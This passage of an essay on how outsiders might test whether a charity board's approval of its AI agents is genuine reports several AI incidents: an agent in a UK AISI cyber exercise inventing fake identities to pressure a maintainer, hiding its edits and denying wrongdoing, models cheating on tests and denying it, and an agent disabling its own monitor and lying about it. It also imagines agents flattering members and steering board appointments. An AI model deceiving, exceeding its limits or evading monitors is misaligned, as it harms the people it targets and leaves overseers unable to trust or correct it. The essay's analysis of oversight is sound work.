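Even an honest organization might be unable to supply the description. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) traces how a task passes from a user to a supervising agent, and then to other agents and tools. As it does, context may shrink and responsibility may become harder to reconstruct. If one agent picked the contracts for a briefing, another summarized them and a third adjusted the tone for each member, there might be no single reason why a member read mostly about delays.

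A dishonest organization could falsify the description. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, described a related case in its August 2026 *Incident Report*. AISI researchers ran a hacking exercise on a simulated network 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organizations on the open internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms.

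In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the request, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* adds that the agent denied wrongdoing and replaced the malicious code with a new variant while claiming to have fixed an accidental mistake.

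The comparison with the charity is limited. The maintainer was a stranger to the agent, not its principal, and refused the code. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against cyber misuse. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it could not solve the exercise within the rules. AISI found no resulting harm and could not be certain when the agent understood that it was dealing with the real world. Still, nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. It was trying to finish its task, which required a human's approval. The charity's agents would face a similar obstacle if the signature rule slowed the deliveries they were trying to speed up. AISI (2026) argues in a later post that the failure matters beyond testing, because people increasingly use AI models for long tasks without supervision.

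AISI discovered the attack because its security team noticed unusual network traffic, and it could reconstruct what happened because it held the transcripts. The agent controlled neither the monitoring nor the transcripts. Asking the agent would have been a worse method. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested five models on cyber tasks and caught all of them cheating, and that most would not admit it when asked. According to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*, OpenAI has described an agent that removed its own monitor and then told a human programmer that it had not.

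An agent's account of itself can mislead without being a plain denial. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations that re-created the exercise. Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. It also often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. Models from other developers showed similar results. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the model's mistakes all favoured carrying on, since it never wrongly concluded that a target was real. The research covers only cybersecurity exercises, and AISI cautions that written reasoning alone cannot show what drove a model's actions.

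That caution also applies to the charity's files. If the agents had recorded that they left out the three failed contracts because those suppliers were unrepresentative, an examiner could not tell from the files whether that was the real reason.

She therefore needs evidence that the organization does not control. After a separate set of incidents, Anthropic signed an agreement with METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. METR gets access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. A charity could go further by sending a copy of every briefing to an outside archive on the day the members receive it, before anyone knows which vote will later be questioned. The archive would show what each member read, though not what the briefings had omitted.

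Outside access may also become less informative over time. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, and that developers typically use one advanced AI agent to monitor another. The Indian Express reports that, in the Mythos 5 case, Anthropic acknowledged that one of its AI monitors would probably not have flagged the behaviour, because the agent's invalid reasoning made that behaviour look justified.

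### Learning to pass the test

An organization that knows how outsiders will test its board can shape the board's endorsements to pass, even without intending to. If the charity's agents tried several styles of briefing and kept whichever led to approvals that members later stood by, they would end up with briefings that rarely caused regret. This would be what Koralus calls rhetoric, the art of changing people's views for practical aims without regard to whether this helps anyone pursue the truth.

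Agents can easily prepare a member to pass tests based on her reaction. Suppose that in month 3 they tell each member, truthfully, that her briefings put first the topics she seems to care about most, and one member is pleased. In month 18 the examiner reveals that her briefings dwelt on delays because she dreaded being blamed for late aid. She feels she already knew this and does not change her mind. She passes both Colburn's question and Christman's test because the agents gave her a flattering version of the history fifteen months earlier.

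Tests based on what the organization did are harder to pass without behaving better. If the examiner checks whether every failed contract appeared in the briefings, the simplest way to pass is to include every failed contract. The agents could still bury the failures on page 90, so she would also have to check prominence, and her list of checks would keep growing. But each added check would improve the briefings, whereas preparing members for disclosure only makes them harder to examine.

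This is a weakness in *Constructive Alignment*, which would make a person's reflective endorsement one of the limits on what an AI system may do. In that model, her preferences and beliefs are hidden variables that the system must infer from what she says and does. The system would therefore estimate for itself whether it was staying within the limit.

*Constructive Alignment* also points out that asking people for their preferences helps form those preferences, and it cites research showing that people who have invested in a failing course of action tend to persist with it. A trustee who has voted to drop the signature rule and then defended her vote to an examiner has new reasons to stand by it that have nothing to do with the contracts.

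An examiner can make preparation harder by varying her questions, picking past votes at random and keeping the results from the agents. Keeping the results secret may be impossible if the agents also handle the members' email and minutes. If she relies on an AI system of her own, it might accept the same bad justifications that Anthropic's monitor would probably have accepted.

### What a pass or a fail is worth

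Hiding evidence and preparing members both lower a test's *catch rate*, the share of influenced endorsements it identifies. A calculation with invented figures shows how much this matters. Suppose that 20 percent of endorsements of AI-run organizations result from the kind of influence the test is meant to detect, and that the test catches 70 percent of these and wrongly flags 10 percent of the genuine ones.

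Suppose that 200 of 1,000 endorsements are influenced and 800 are genuine. If 140 of the influenced ones and 80 of the genuine ones fail the test, the chance that a failed endorsement is influenced is 140 out of 220, or about 64 percent. The other 60 influenced endorsements and 720 genuine ones pass, so the chance that a passing endorsement is influenced is 60 out of 780, or about 8 percent.

Suppose that the organizations hide enough to cut the catch rate to 20 percent. The test then fails only 40 influenced endorsements but still fails 80 genuine ones, and it passes 160 influenced endorsements along with the same 720 genuine ones. The table also shows a test with the same low catch rate that flags only 1 percent of genuine endorsements.

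| Catch rate | Genuine endorsements wrongly flagged | Chance of influence after a pass | Chance of influence after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 10% | 8% | 64% |
| 20% | 10% | 18% | 33% |
| 20% | 1% | 17% | 83% |

These figures are discouraging for certification. When an organization hides evidence well, a pass lowers the chance of influence only from 20 percent to 18. The examiner cannot tell from the pass whether the organization is hiding evidence, because successful hiding also produces passes. If her test caught 95 percent of influenced endorsements, a pass would lower the chance of influence to a little over 1 percent, and she could certify an endorsement with some confidence. But nobody could claim such a rate without an independent record of nearly everything the agents had done.

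A measured error rate might not last either. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 transcript from one point, the model began the attack in 83 percent of the replays. Three other models did so in 0 to 13 percent. If conduct varies this much between models, an examiner would have to remeasure her test's error rates whenever the charity replaced its AI agents.

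The tests are better at disqualifying an endorsement than at certifying one, but only if they rarely flag genuine endorsements. With the catch rate at 20 percent and false alarms at 10 percent, a fail raises the chance of influence from 20 to 33 percent. Two out of three failed endorsements would still be genuine, so such a fail justifies only a closer look. If the test wrongly flags only 1 percent of genuine endorsements, a fail raises the chance to 83 percent, even though the organizations hide most of the evidence. The examiner should therefore disqualify an endorsement only on findings that are rare when nothing is wrong, such as briefings that left out every contract that failed. A member's unease about how she was persuaded is not enough, because conscientious people often feel uneasy.

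*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) arrives at a similar asymmetry from theory. It notes that a preference for career over relationships looks the same whether it comes from ambition or social pressure. Economists and philosophers have tried to correct for this by excluding choices made while addicted, or by asking what people would want with full information. The paper objects that somebody has to decide what counts as full information, and that a list of preferences cannot settle this. It also objects that such methods can only remove obviously distorted preferences, and do not show which of the remaining ones express what people value. It favors models that also represent why people hold their values, though it describes such models as still mostly theoretical.

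All the figures depend on the assumption that influence produces 20 percent of endorsements, and nobody has measured the real share. If it were 50 percent, an endorsement that passed the test that catches 20 percent of influenced endorsements and wrongly flags 10 percent of the others would have a 47 percent chance of being a product of influence.

### Five members, one vote

Testing five people instead of one raises the chance of a false alarm. Suppose again that the test wrongly flags 10 percent of genuine approvals, and that its mistakes about different members are independent. If all five members genuinely approve, the chance that it flags at least one of them is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. A donor who rejected the whole vote whenever a single member failed would often reject a vote in which every approval was genuine.

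She could reject the vote only if at least three members failed, since that would leave fewer than the three sound votes needed for a majority. Her chance of rejecting a wholly genuine vote would then fall below 1 percent. If all five members had been influenced, she would still reject the vote 84 percent of the time at a catch rate of 70 percent, but only 6 percent of the time at a catch rate of 20 percent. In practice the mistakes would not be independent, because the same agents briefed all five members, and whatever hid the influence on one would probably hide it on the others.

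Whether the 5 to 0 vote stands without the doubtful votes depends on the version. In version C, setting aside only the votes of the anxious member and the pioneer leaves a count of 3 to 0, so the majority survives. In version B, setting aside the votes of everyone who changed their mind leaves only the vote of the member who had always opposed the signature rule. A count of 1 to 0 would carry the motion if the charity required only a majority of the votes cast, so the examiner should insist on three sound votes. She should not just restore the other members' votes from month 0, because that would assume they would have learned nothing from eighteen months of honest reports.

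In version D, there is still a majority without the two newcomers' votes. But the influence affected who sat on the board, so she has to examine the appointments.

Suppose 40 percent of the people qualified to serve would drop the signature rule. Two qualified people chosen at random would both favour dropping it 16 percent of the time, so two such appointments prove little. If the agents had suggested ten successful candidates over several years and all ten favoured dropping the rule, the probability of this by chance would be about 1 in 10,000. Testing each member individually could not reveal the pattern, and each of the ten might hold the view for excellent reasons of his own.

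This pattern can arise without bad intent. Human chairs also prefer colleagues who agree with them, and people who like AI agents may be more willing to join a charity that uses them. But the more members the agents have suggested, the less outsiders can learn about the agents from the board's approval. The charity could avoid the problem by having somebody else propose candidates, and an examiner could ask departing members why they left. If they say that the agents buried their objections or made their work on the board miserable, she has some evidence about whether members could disagree.

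### The case for using the tests

Outsiders will draw conclusions from a board's approval whether or not they test it, and the tests let them treat an informed board differently from a misled one. Outsiders who accept every approval give an organization that misleads its board the same credit as one that informs it, while those who ignore every approval lose the judgment of people who may know the charity better than any donor does.

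An organization that expects outsiders to check for omitted failures, tailored briefings or one-sided nominations also has a reason to keep complete records. If the burden of proof falls on the organization, as it can in cases of undue influence, it gains nothing by withholding them.

The AISI incident partly supports this case. The maintainer had no stake in the agent's success and refused the code despite pressure from several invented people. Independent human review worked, although AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

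Mistakes are also cheap as long as a failed test leads donors only to discount a vote and does not cancel it.

### The case against

The tests give power to whoever administers them. *Positive Alignment* (2026), on AI systems designed to support human flourishing, asks when such a system may resist a person's stated preferences for their long-term good, and who has the standing to define that good. The tests raise the same question of who has the standing to declare that a board's approval is not its own.

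The organization itself might claim that standing. Suppose that in month 24 newspapers report the three failed contracts, and the board votes 4 to 1 to restore the signature rule. The AI agents could object that alarming headlines had shaped the members' views, and that the members could not name everything that had influenced them and would be embarrassed by some of it. These claims might all be true, but an organization that could disqualify its principals' objections on such grounds would no longer be under their control.

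Under agency law, an agent needs the principal's assent, so a flaw in the principal's refusal does not give the agent permission. By analogy, examiners could apply the tests only to approvals that extend an organization's powers or that the organization cites in its own favour. A board that wants to take powers back would then not have to prove that the wish is its own. This would leave the board exposed to manipulation by people who want the AI agents stopped. But the members could usually lift an unnecessary restriction later, and they might find it much harder to recover a power they had wrongly given away.

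Another objection is that the tests may discredit the people an examiner flags. Xu and colleagues criticize rules that protect "vulnerable groups" by classifying people, partly because the label then justifies overriding a person's own account of what she needs. They want any assessment to lapse when the situation that prompted it ends. If an examiner finds that briefings swayed a trustee's vote in month 18, the other members may discount whatever she says in month 30. The finding should therefore apply only to that vote.

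A pass can also do harm. A pass that lowers the estimated chance of influence from 20 percent to 18 is nearly worthless as a certificate, but the charity could still print it in its annual report. Donors who read it might then look at the charity less closely than if there had been no test.

An opponent of the tests could propose that examiners stop asking whose preference it is and check instead that the board can find out what the agents are doing, change their instructions and replace them. These powers matter because, according to *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, an AI delegate may act on a person's stated objective while gradually narrowing her capacity to revise it. They are also much easier to verify than the origin of a preference. The proposal would suit anyone who wants to prevent a loss of control, but it would not tell a donor whether to believe the members when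 they say that the charity is doing well. A board could keep all these powers and never use them because it had read only what the agents sent.
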